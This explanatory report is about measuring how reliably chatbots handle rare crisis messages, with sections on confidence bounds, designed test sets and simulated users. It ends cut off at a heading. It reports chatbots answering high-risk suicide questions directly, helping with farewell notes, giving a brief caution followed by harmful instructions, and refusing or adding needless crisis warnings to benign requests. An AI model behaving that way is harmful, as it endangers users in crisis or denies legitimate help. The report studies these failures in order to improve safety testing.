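# Testing whether chatbots reliably act on rare safety-critical messages, such as a user in crisis

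## What is being tested and how rare failures are counted

Companies that run chatbots want them to respond to certain messages in a particular way. The best-known case is crisis referral, in which the chatbot should respond with care to a user who writes that they are thinking of suicide and point them to a crisis line. Signs of psychosis and threats to harm someone else also call for special handling. Such messages make up a tiny share of what a chatbot receives, and people word them in many different ways, but a wrong response can do grave harm. Developers and outside researchers therefore want to know how often a system fails on them. Trying a few hundred examples and counting the failures gives only a rough answer, largely because a sample that small may contain few or no failures when failures are rare.

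### The trigger, the response and the two errors

A trigger is a message or conversation that should prompt special handling, which is called the safety behaviour. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that when someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings, and direct them to professional help. In the United States this is 988, the suicide and crisis line; in Britain it is Samaritans; and elsewhere it is an online directory of helplines. A tester has to decide which of these elements a response must contain to pass. A warm reply that omits the helpline number may pass one test and fail another, so the two tests would give different failure rates for the same system.

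A trigger also doesn't always fit in one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, including signs from a separate conversation. A test made up of single messages contains no such triggers.

The system can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. A miss is a trigger that does not produce the safety behaviour, and the miss rate is the share of triggers from a stated population that are missed. A false alarm is the safety behaviour occurring when it isn't needed, as when a novelist asks about a plot and gets a list of helplines. It is easy to reduce one error by allowing more of the other. A chatbot that ended every reply with a crisis number would never omit one, but its users would soon stop reading it. Engineers who test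 physical detectors face the same trade-off. In *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Lu (2020) warns that a detection rate close to 1 can come with an intolerable false alarm rate.

A useful report therefore covers both missed crises and false alarms. Anthropic reported on both for its Claude models in December 2025. On single requests involving clear risk, its three newest models responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. On benign requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, they refused 0.075% of the time or less. The refusal figure does not include false alarms in which the model answers but adds an unneeded crisis message.

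Several parts of a product may act on a trigger. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to respond well and also gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of each conversation on Claude.ai. Separately, a classifier (a small AI model) scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, and the site shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline when it finds them. Anthropic's help page says crisis resources may appear in a banner or in Claude's response. A mechanism like the banner, added to the model's response, is a safeguard layer. Since May 2026, OpenAI has offered another, an optional feature called Trusted Contact that connects users at risk with someone they chose beforehand, as NPR reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

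The model and the classifier can fail in different ways. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. It also found that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and let through what they should have blocked. How much a classifier helps depends on whether it misses the same messages as the model. Suppose the model misses 2% of triggers and the classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.1% of triggers. If they miss the same indirect messages, both can fail on as many as 2%, in which case the classifier catches none of the model's misses. Reports should therefore state whether a miss rate is for the model alone or the whole product.

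### Two sources of chance

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next fragment of text from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same message can get different responses. Whether a user meets a failure therefore depends on two random draws, the message that arrives and the response the model samples for it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats queries as draws from a distribution that describes real use, and the model's response to each query as a draw from a distribution over outputs. This report calls the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its per-message failure probability. Jones and colleagues found that this probability is below 1% but not zero for many queries, so a message that gets a safe response on nearly every attempt can still occasionally get a dangerous one.

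Write q(x) for the failure probability of message x, and w(x) for the share of all triggers that take exactly that form. The miss rate p is then the weighted average

p = Σ w(x) q(x),

with the sum running over every trigger that users might send. The weights come from the usage distribution, the mix of messages that real users send with their true frequencies.

Very different systems can have the same value of p. In one system, every trigger has a 1% chance of failing. In another, 99 triggers in 100 never fail and the remaining one always does. Both have a miss rate of 1%. A user whom the first system fails will almost certainly get the crisis line by sending the message again, but in the second system, repeating a failed message never works. A test that draws triggers at random and takes a single response to each will measure p correctly for both systems but cannot tell them apart. Sampling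 a thousand responses to one message gives a precise estimate of q for that message but leaves p almost unknown.

### How rare the triggers are

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that contain a trigger. The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The two figures differ in scope as well as unit, because only the message figure includes implicit indicators. OpenAI called them an initial analysis that might change materially, because with events this rare, a small change in the detection method changes the result considerably. NPR was still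 basing its own estimate on them in September 2026.

A small percentage of a very large user base is still a large number of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week, as Dawn reported in *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). At a hypothetical miss rate of 1%, counting each person once, the system would fail 12,000 people a week. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the same share still applied, the system would fail 13,500 people a week. Counting each person once also understates the risk for people who send several triggers. Someone who sends ten, each with an independent 1% chance of a miss, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one miss.

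Low prevalence makes the miss rate hard to measure. At a prevalence of 0.05%, one message in 2,000 is a trigger, so a tester who wanted 3,000 triggers from a random sample of traffic would have to collect about 6 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take some 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

A classifier can pick out likely triggers first, but because triggers are so rare, most of the messages it flags may be false positives. If a million messages contain about 500 triggers, a classifier that catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 475 triggers and flag 9,995 other messages. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be genuine. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter threshold would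 reduce the false flags, but it would also drop more real triggers from the sample, probably starting with the indirectly worded ones. The chatbot may well handle those worst, in which case the measured miss rate would be too low.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester draws n triggers independently from the population of interest, takes one response to each, labels every response correctly, and finds no misses. The true miss rate could still be above zero.

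If the true rate is p, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a run of 100 trials comes out clean 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence against a 1% miss rate. As n grows, the chance of a clean run falls. The usual convention is to ask which value of p would make the clean run a 5% event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

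Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot passes every trial in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. Under the exact equation, a bound of 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the 1% bound requires 459 trials without a failure.

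The rule became known through medicine. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no disasters. None of the series Eypasch examined included a major vascular injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in some series and 12 in 100 in others. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that never appeared during a drug's trials, and that it can overstate how frequent the side effect is. This is because the rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

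The true miss rate can still exceed this upper limit. The 95% describes how often the procedure works, since a system with a miss rate of 1% or more would get through 299 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time. A system that fails one trigger in 200 would do so about 22% of the time. Calculating how probable different miss rates are requires an assumption about how likely each one was before the test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that the rule agrees with a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and that most other common starting assumptions give a different limit. They also corrected the mistake of treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, a new run of 3,000 trials would contain more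 than three misses about 35% of the time.

At ChatGPT's scale, a system that passes 299 trials without a failure could still fail nearly 12,000 people a week. Passing 3,000 trials without a failure lowers that upper bound to about 1,200 people. To lower it to 12, a tester would need about 300,000 independent triggers without a miss, and would have to search 600 million randomly sampled messages to find that many.

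### When the count is not zero

Most tests of a reasonable size find some failures. The textbook confidence interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. It is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a test finds no misses, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the system were certain never to miss.

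The usual replacement is the exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, which Lu sets out. It extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any count. If s misses occur in n trials, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the miss rate at which a result of s or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.025, with k running from 0 to s.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of s or more misses is 2.5%, and it is 0 when s is 0. Three misses in 3,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.1%, give an interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%. For 1.2 million people a week, that interval corresponds to roughly 250 to 3,500 failures.

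A tester who cares only about the upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% chance of error at that end, as the rule of three does. The limits then have the same form as before, with a larger numerator. The figures for one, two and three misses follow from Lu's table of values for rare events.

| Misses observed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95%, one-sided) | Trials needed to bound it at 1% | Trials needed to bound it at 0.1% |
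|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | about 7,800 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no misses. A single miss raises that to 473, an increase of more than half. The tester must also choose the number of trials before starting. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees a miss, and then adds 174 more has given the system two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. It also doesn't hold if a developer fixes the one failure and reruns the same 299 messages, because the fix was based on one of those messages.

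*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that the exact interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is, while shorter approximate intervals reach that probability only on average and can fall below it for some values. For a safety claim, the wider interval seems worth the extra trials. The margin of error also has to suit the size of the rate being estimated, as *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) emphasizes in comparing the exact method with three approximate ones. A margin of one percentage point is respectable in an opinion poll but useless for a miss rate of around 0.1%.

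### What the calculation assumes

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, come from the population of interest, and are labeled correctly. Fifty rewordings of one situation are weaker evidence than fifty separately drawn triggers. The labels are also open to some doubt, since OpenAI found that clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Published scores most plainly fail to meet the assumption that test cases represent the population of real messages, often by design. OpenAI's test for suicide and self-harm consists of more than 1,000 conversations, on which its automated grading rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 91% compliant with the desired behaviour and the previous version 77%. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.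 With 1,000 trials, the exact interval around 91% is only a few points wide, but it applies only to that collection of hard cases. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore not give the number of weekly failures. An easy test can instead understate the failure rate, since a system may handle thousands of plainly worded triggers correctly and still miss the indirect ones.

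Even a perfect sample could be too small to catch rare failures. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to show up in testing can therefore happen every day after deployment.

People who work on the problem have responded to this arithmetic in four ways. Some list the situations and wordings that matter and test each one, accepting that the resulting score does not estimate the miss rate in real use. Others study real conversations, the only place where triggers occur in their true proportions, and accept that finding the triggers is laborious and that the classifiers used to help make errors. Jones and colleagues measure small failure probabilities for individual messages, including messages that passed when tried once, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities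 to the volume of actual use. A fourth group doubts that any feasible number of trials can show that a system is reliable on messages this rare and serious, so they would not base the case for reliability on testing.

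## The case for designed test sets that cover many kinds of message

A random sample of chatbot traffic contains few triggers, and most of those are common kinds. If one trigger in 200 comes from a teenager who hints at a plan late in a long conversation, the 500 or so triggers in a million messages will include only two or three such cases. Someone can write a few dozen of them in an afternoon. People who favour designed test sets therefore list the kinds of message that should set off the safety behaviour, write or collect examples of each, and check the system's response to every kind before release, to catch failures before they harm anyone.

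A designed set can also expose a fault without an estimate of how common it is. If a chatbot helps a distressed user write a farewell note, the developer has a fault to fix whether such requests make up 1% of triggers or 0.001%.

### Listing the kinds of trigger

The design starts with a taxonomy, a list of the situations in which the system should act. Clinicians usually help to write it, because someone who injures themselves without wanting to die needs a different response from someone who is planning suicide. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) lists six categories of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, misuse of drugs or alcohol (or withdrawal from them), and risk-taking. A seventh label covers messages that show no crisis. The first draft had no category for statements about dangerous behaviour, so the study's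 panel added risk-taking using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions for assessing suicide risk.

To fill the categories, the team pooled 239,606 user messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. Existing labels covered only 0.5% of the messages and were often wrong, so the team discarded them. The team then drew 206 messages at random for four experts to label and another 2,046 for testing. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled the test messages, because its labels for those 206 had matched the experts' labels at least as well as the experts' labels matched one another.

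The random draw left few messages in the rare categories. Of the 2,044 test messages that received a stable label, 1,231 showed no crisis, 380 showed suicidal ideation and 139 showed self-harm, but only 21 showed violent thoughts and 19 showed risk-taking. Even if a model handled all 19 risk-taking messages correctly, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that category would be about 15%. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that this imbalance mirrors real-world prevalence. That seems doubtful, since the pool came from mental health datasets and 18.6% of the sample showed suicidal ideation, whereas OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages do. A designer who wanted coverage would instead set a quota for each category. If a model handled 300 messages in each category without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate in each would be 1%, provided the 300 were a fair sample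 of that category.

The breakdown by category was still informative. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered every message three times, and gpt-4o-mini, again the judge, scored each response from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). xAI's grok-4-fast gave harmful responses 2.79% of the time overall, but 17.51% of the time on self-harm messages. The overall rate was much lower largely because most messages in the set showed no crisis, and responses to such messages are rarely harmful. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave harmful responses 0.26% of the time overall and less than 1.2% of the time in every category.

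In the smallest categories, the percentages depend on very few responses. Three of gpt-5-nano's 57 responses to risk-taking messages (5.26%) scored in the bottom third of the scale, and all three could be answers to the same message.

The rate of harmful responses also differs from the miss rate. GPT-4o-mini had the second-lowest rate of harmful responses, 0.47%, but the lowest average score of the five models. It often answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with a stock apology and a general suggestion to see a professional. The judge typically scored these replies as 3, but a tester who required a crisis line would count some of them as misses.

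All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information that would be harmless coming from most people. They were more likely to answer these factually without checking on the user's safety, even when a model could label the same message as a sign of crisis.

### Combining the dimensions

A list of topics is therefore too coarse. Two messages about suicide can differ in how severe the danger is, how directly the writer expresses it, what language and slang the writer uses, how old the writer is, and where the message falls in the conversation. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) tested models that sort journal entries by risk. It used 125 synthetic entries that deliberately varied in the presence and severity of suicidal ideation, and in readability, length and use of emojis.

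Suppose a designer picks five dimensions and gives each of them three values. Full crossing, which tests every combination, needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 scenarios. With 300 messages for each combination, the test set would contain 72,900 messages. A sixth dimension with three values, such as language, would triple both numbers.

Software engineers face the same growth when a program has many settings, and they use covering arrays to contain it. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of values, which makes 90 combinations to cover. A single test covers 10 of them, so no list could do it in fewer than 9 tests. The smallest array that works has 11, and this is one:

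| Test | Severity | Directness | Wording | Writer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wish to be dead | stated | standard | adult | first message |
| 2 | wish to be dead | hinted | slang | older adult | late |
| 3 | plan | stated | slang | older adult | middle |
| 4 | active thoughts | implied by a request | standard | older adult | middle |
| 5 | active thoughts | hinted | misspelled | adult | middle |
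| 6 | active thoughts | hinted | slang | teenager | first message |
| 7 | wish to be dead | implied by a request | misspelled | teenager | middle |
| 8 | active thoughts | stated | misspelled | teenager | late |
| 9 | plan | hinted | standard | teenager | late |
| 10 | plan | implied by a request | slang | adult | late |
| 11 | plan | implied by a request | misspelled | older adult | first message |

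The saving increases with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and 14 tests can cover every pair.

A pairwise array covers every pair of values, but not necessarily every combination of three. The five factors have 270 three-way combinations, and 11 tests can cover at most 110 of them. For example, no test in the table has a teenager with a plan who implies it only through a request, although each pair of those features appears in at least one test. Covering all 270 combinations takes 33 tests.

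Engineers accept pairwise arrays because most of the software faults they have traced depended on one setting or on two together. Those faults were in programs with explicit settings, and the pattern may not hold for a language model, whose response can depend on several cues at once or on a phrase that no column describes. Each row also only describes a message, so a chatbot that passes one message written to fit test 9 could fail another that fits it equally well.

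### Changing a message and predicting the effect

When test 9 fails, the cause could be the hint, the writer's age, the length of the conversation or some combination of them. The tester can investigate by changing one feature at a time. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which made this a general method for testing language software. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with an obvious right answer. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as a person's name, and a directional test changes something that should alter the output in a predictable way. In their user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

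Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate to each other without requiring the tester to know the exact right output for either. This suits chatbots because a message from someone in crisis has no single correct reply. Adding a spelling mistake or a remark about the weather to the message may change the wording of the response, but the response should still include the crisis line. If the user mentions living in Britain, the number should change to a British one. If the message turns out to be dialogue from a novel, the crisis line will often be unnecessary, so testing this case catches false alarms. Directional tests also expose a chatbot that attaches the same helpline to every reply, which would pass every invariance test of whether the number appears.

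Chatbot responses vary by chance, so one response to each version of a message is weak evidence that the wording matters. If a chatbot fails 5% of the time on both versions, one sample of each will give one pass and one failure 9.5% of the time, even though the change in wording has no effect. The tester has to sample each version repeatedly before attributing a difference to the wording.

*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes what amounts to a large directional test by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics, the process of an attempt, and requests for therapeutic guidance. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that a direct answer could help someone to harm themselves.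 The researchers then put each question 100 times to each of the late-2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and two of them coded all 9,000 responses as direct or not. If the chatbots' behavior had matched the clinicians' ratings, direct answers would have become rarer at each step up in risk.

The chatbots agreed with the clinicians mainly at the extremes. None of them directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk ones, though Gemini did so only 25% of the time. At the high-risk level, one step below the top, ChatGPT still answered directly 78% of the time and Claude 69%, compared with 20% for Gemini. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, add that the odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high levels did not differ significantly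 from the odds at the very low level. A test with only the most obvious questions would have found almost nothing wrong. The graded questions also revealed overly cautious responses. For example, ChatGPT often gave no direct answer when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred users to a hotline, it gave an outdated number.

The 9,000 responses come from only 30 questions, an average of six at each risk level. ChatGPT's 78% could mean that it answered each high-risk question about four times in five, or that it always answered most of them and never answered the rest. McBain's team also acknowledged that a chatbot might refuse a question because it contains a keyword, not because it is risky. A tester could distinguish these explanations by using pairs of questions that share a keyword but in which only one question is dangerous.

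Other researchers can reuse a fixed set. *Beyond Simulations* asked Ash, a mental health chatbot, and several GPT models the same 30 questions 100 times each, with a language model in place of the human coders. Reuse makes results comparable across systems and years. It also gives developers time to tune their models to the known questions, after which a good score is weak evidence of how the models answer other questions.

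In a study at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues gave 29 chatbots a series of messages based on the Columbia scale. The messages grew more severe within one conversation, from low mood to an imminent suicide attempt. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of the chatbots were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose models. The researchers checked whether each chatbot recommended professional help, gave the correct emergency number and stated its own limits. They rated none of the chatbots' responses as adequate, 15 as marginal and 14 as inadequate.

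Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave an emergency number for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that only just over half of the apps could give the right number even after the tester had entered a location. A test run entirely from the United States would have missed this problem, because most of the wrong numbers were American.

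The study found no adequate responses from 29 chatbots, which is strong evidence about products of this type. If the 29 were a random sample, fewer than about 10% of such products would meet the standard, by the same calculation that bounds a miss rate. It is much weaker evidence about how often any one chatbot fails, because the study tested each with a single series of messages. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that the prompts may not represent real ones, though she considered the results relevant.

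### Simulated users

A scripted message can't be adapted to the chatbot's last reply. A real user may deny any danger when asked, change the subject, or mention suicide in passing after twenty messages about work. To test many such conversations, some designers have a second language model play the user.

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) built an open-source test of this kind, limited to suicide risk. Most of them work at Spring Health, a mental health company. In their test, a language model plays a user in conversation with the chatbot, a second model judges the conversation against a rubric that clinicians wrote, and a program adds up the ratings.

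The simulated users follow 100 written personas. The clinicians first set the mix of suicide risk: 30 personas at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low, and 10 at no risk as a control group. Within each group, the team randomly and independently assigned other attributes, such as age, gender, financial stress, history of suicidal thoughts, willingness to disclose them, social isolation and recent triggering events. Language models wrote the biographies and suggested opening phrases, and clinicians checked the final list.

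Random assignment is simpler than a covering array but lacks its guarantee of coverage. If each attribute had three equally likely values, a given pair of values would be missing from the 30 high-risk personas about 3% of the time, and a given set of three values about 32% of the time. Assigning attributes independently also produces a population unlike the real one, where isolation, for example, probably goes with higher risk. This helps a test of coverage because unusual combinations appear more often than they would in a survey, but it also means that an average over the 100 personas does not describe average users.

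Getting the simulated users to behave like people took several attempts. In early versions they wrote several polished paragraphs per message, described their states of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed them to match their language to the persona and to end the conversation once they expected nothing more useful from it. Many then left in apparent frustration. The team also left race out of the personas and did not tell the model the personas' names, because models tend to stereotype the people they simulate.

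The rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, keeps a supportive style, and respects the limits of an AI. For each part, the judge answers short questions in decreasing order of severity. There are up to 35 questions in total, mostly yes or no. The first harmful behaviour the judge finds determines the rating for that part, so a developer learns which behaviour caused the low mark. The judge's agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77 after correction for chance.

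The recommended run has two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona and costs about $220. It includes 60 conversations with high-risk personas. If none of these went badly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5% assuming all 60 were independent, and nearer 10% if the two conversations with the same persona always had the same outcome. The run is therefore too small to detect rare failures. It is also only in English and uses mainly US-based personas. It rates only the model's text, so a crisis banner would not improve a product's score.

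Axios' *Study* (2026) described a larger test by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. To make the simulated users more realistic, it used anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found by scanning their users' chats. The companies did not share the conversations themselves. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent.

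The newer models often recommended support and supplied the harmful material in the same response. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in grok-4-fast, which would give a brief caution and then the instructions. A judge that checked only for a helpline number would pass such responses, so a designed test set needs to list what a response must not contain as well as what it must contain.

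### Deliberately hard test sets

A developer whose model already handles most triggers well learns little from easy cases. Suppose the old version misses 0.2% of ordinary triggers and the new one misses 0.1%. A tester would need about 23,500 triggers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With a set so hard that the versions fail 23% and 9% of the time, about 100 for each would be enough.

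Those are the failure rates of the previous and updated GPT-5 on OpenAI's October 2025 test for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wants such test sets to stay hard enough that no model scores near 100%, because a test that every version passes cannot show further progress. Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers.

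The choice of test cases can exaggerate improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the sets around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. On a new set about delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version scored 27.3% and the October version 92.6%. If some cases came from the August model's own failures, its low score partly reflects how OpenAI picked them. If a tester collects messages that a model failed once but fails only 30% of the time, the unchanged model would pass about 70% of them on a second run. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would score even higher.

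Scores also depend on what counts as a pass. The addendum reports whether the model avoided disallowed content. The October version scored 93.3% on messages that express an intention to self-harm and 89.0% on requests for instructions, but a reply can pass this test without mentioning a crisis line. The same version scored 91% on the test for suicide and self-harm, which measures compliance with the fuller description of desired behaviour, so the scores are not interchangeable.

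OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a main benchmark that uses conversations representative of difficult examples from real traffic. OpenAI made the test harder because models were scoring close to the maximum on earlier sets. It tests the model without system-level safeguards, so that a classifier cannot hide a weakness in the model. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the main safety evaluations. In a separate measurement, Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings.

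Other sets in the card cover the indirect triggers that earlier models handled poorly. In the card's conversations about self-harm and violence, the user's intention usually becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI runs these prompts first on the model alone, then with a safeguard layer that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It also runs six sets for users under 18, including one on self-harm, with its protections for teenagers switched on.

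Published gains on hard sets can be hard to interpret. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. That could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 40% to 60%, which would leave four in ten responses unsafe. The Astra card also cautions against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets over time.

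### Scores on chosen cases and misses in use

The main objection to designed sets is that their scores are not miss rates. OpenAI repeats its own warning about this in the Astra card, and adds that the results for teenagers do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. A score on a designed set weights each kind of message by how many examples the designer included, not by how often users send it.

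This can reverse a comparison between two systems. The figures here are hypothetical:

| Kind of trigger | Share of real triggers | Miss rate of system A | Miss rate of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Hinted | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Implied by a request | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Equal numbers of each, as in a designed set | | 7.4% | 1% |
| Real proportions | | 0.47% | 1% |

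System A looks seven times worse than system B on the designed set, but in use it misses fewer than half as many people. A defender of the designed set can correctly reply that A fails one in five of the users who imply their intention through a request, which the figure of 0.47% does not show. A developer needs the failure rate for each kind of trigger to decide what to repair, and also needs to know how common each kind is to estimate how many people the system fails.

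In principle, a tester could estimate the overall miss rate by measuring the miss rate for each kind of message and weighting it by how common that kind is in real conversations. This works only if the test examples of each kind are typical of it. If a developer fills the "hinted" category with hints that earlier models missed, those examples will be harder than typical ones, and no choice of weights will correct for that.

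A designed set also covers only the dimensions its designers thought of. The 11 tests in the array cover every pair of values, but they could all be in English, and none has to involve a farewell note or a warning sign from another conversation. The set in *Between Help and Harm* leaves out earlier turns. VERA-MH has many turns but treats each conversation separately, so it cannot include a user who first showed signs of distress the week before. Designers can add a dimension once they know it matters. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that the remedy is to anticipate failures and edge cases, but Transluce's own simulations drew on patterns from real users' chats.

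## The case for measuring failures in real conversations

Real conversations are also the only source for the weights w(x) in the miss rate formula, p = Σ w(x) q(x). Here w(x) is the share of real triggers that take the form x, which depends on what users write, and q(x) is the chance that the chatbot fails on that form. A designed test can measure q(x) only for the messages its designers thought of. People who favour testing on real use argue that, without the weights, a test's failure rate doesn't show how often the chatbot fails the people who rely on it. A sample of real triggers also contains wordings that no designer would have thought of.

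OpenAI has published evidence that hard tests and real use can diverge. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set the scores of four GPT-5 models on the company's hard prompts, which had drawn bad responses from earlier models, beside the rate of bad responses in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. For self-harm the figures were:

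| Model | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 responses in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the hard prompts and about the same in real conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by 72% on the hard prompts and by 26% in real conversations. The rates for real conversations, in the last column, are based on small counts: roughly 10 unsafe responses for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, whose sample was more than three times as large. Those counts are too small to show that the true rate fell at all, but they make a fall of 72% unlikely.

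Across nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of them, about what chance would produce. This result slightly understates the value of the hard prompts, because three of the six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not detect a change.

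The real-use column counts unsafe help with self-harm or suicide as a share of all responses, on any subject, so it isn't a miss rate either. A reply that only leaves out the crisis line isn't counted. OpenAI earlier estimated that about 50 in 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If that held here, and every unsafe response followed such a message, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean that about 7% of those messages got an unsafe response. The two figures cover different users and dates, so the 7% is only an illustration, but it shows that a serious failure rate can look small when it is measured against all traffic.

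### The operational profile

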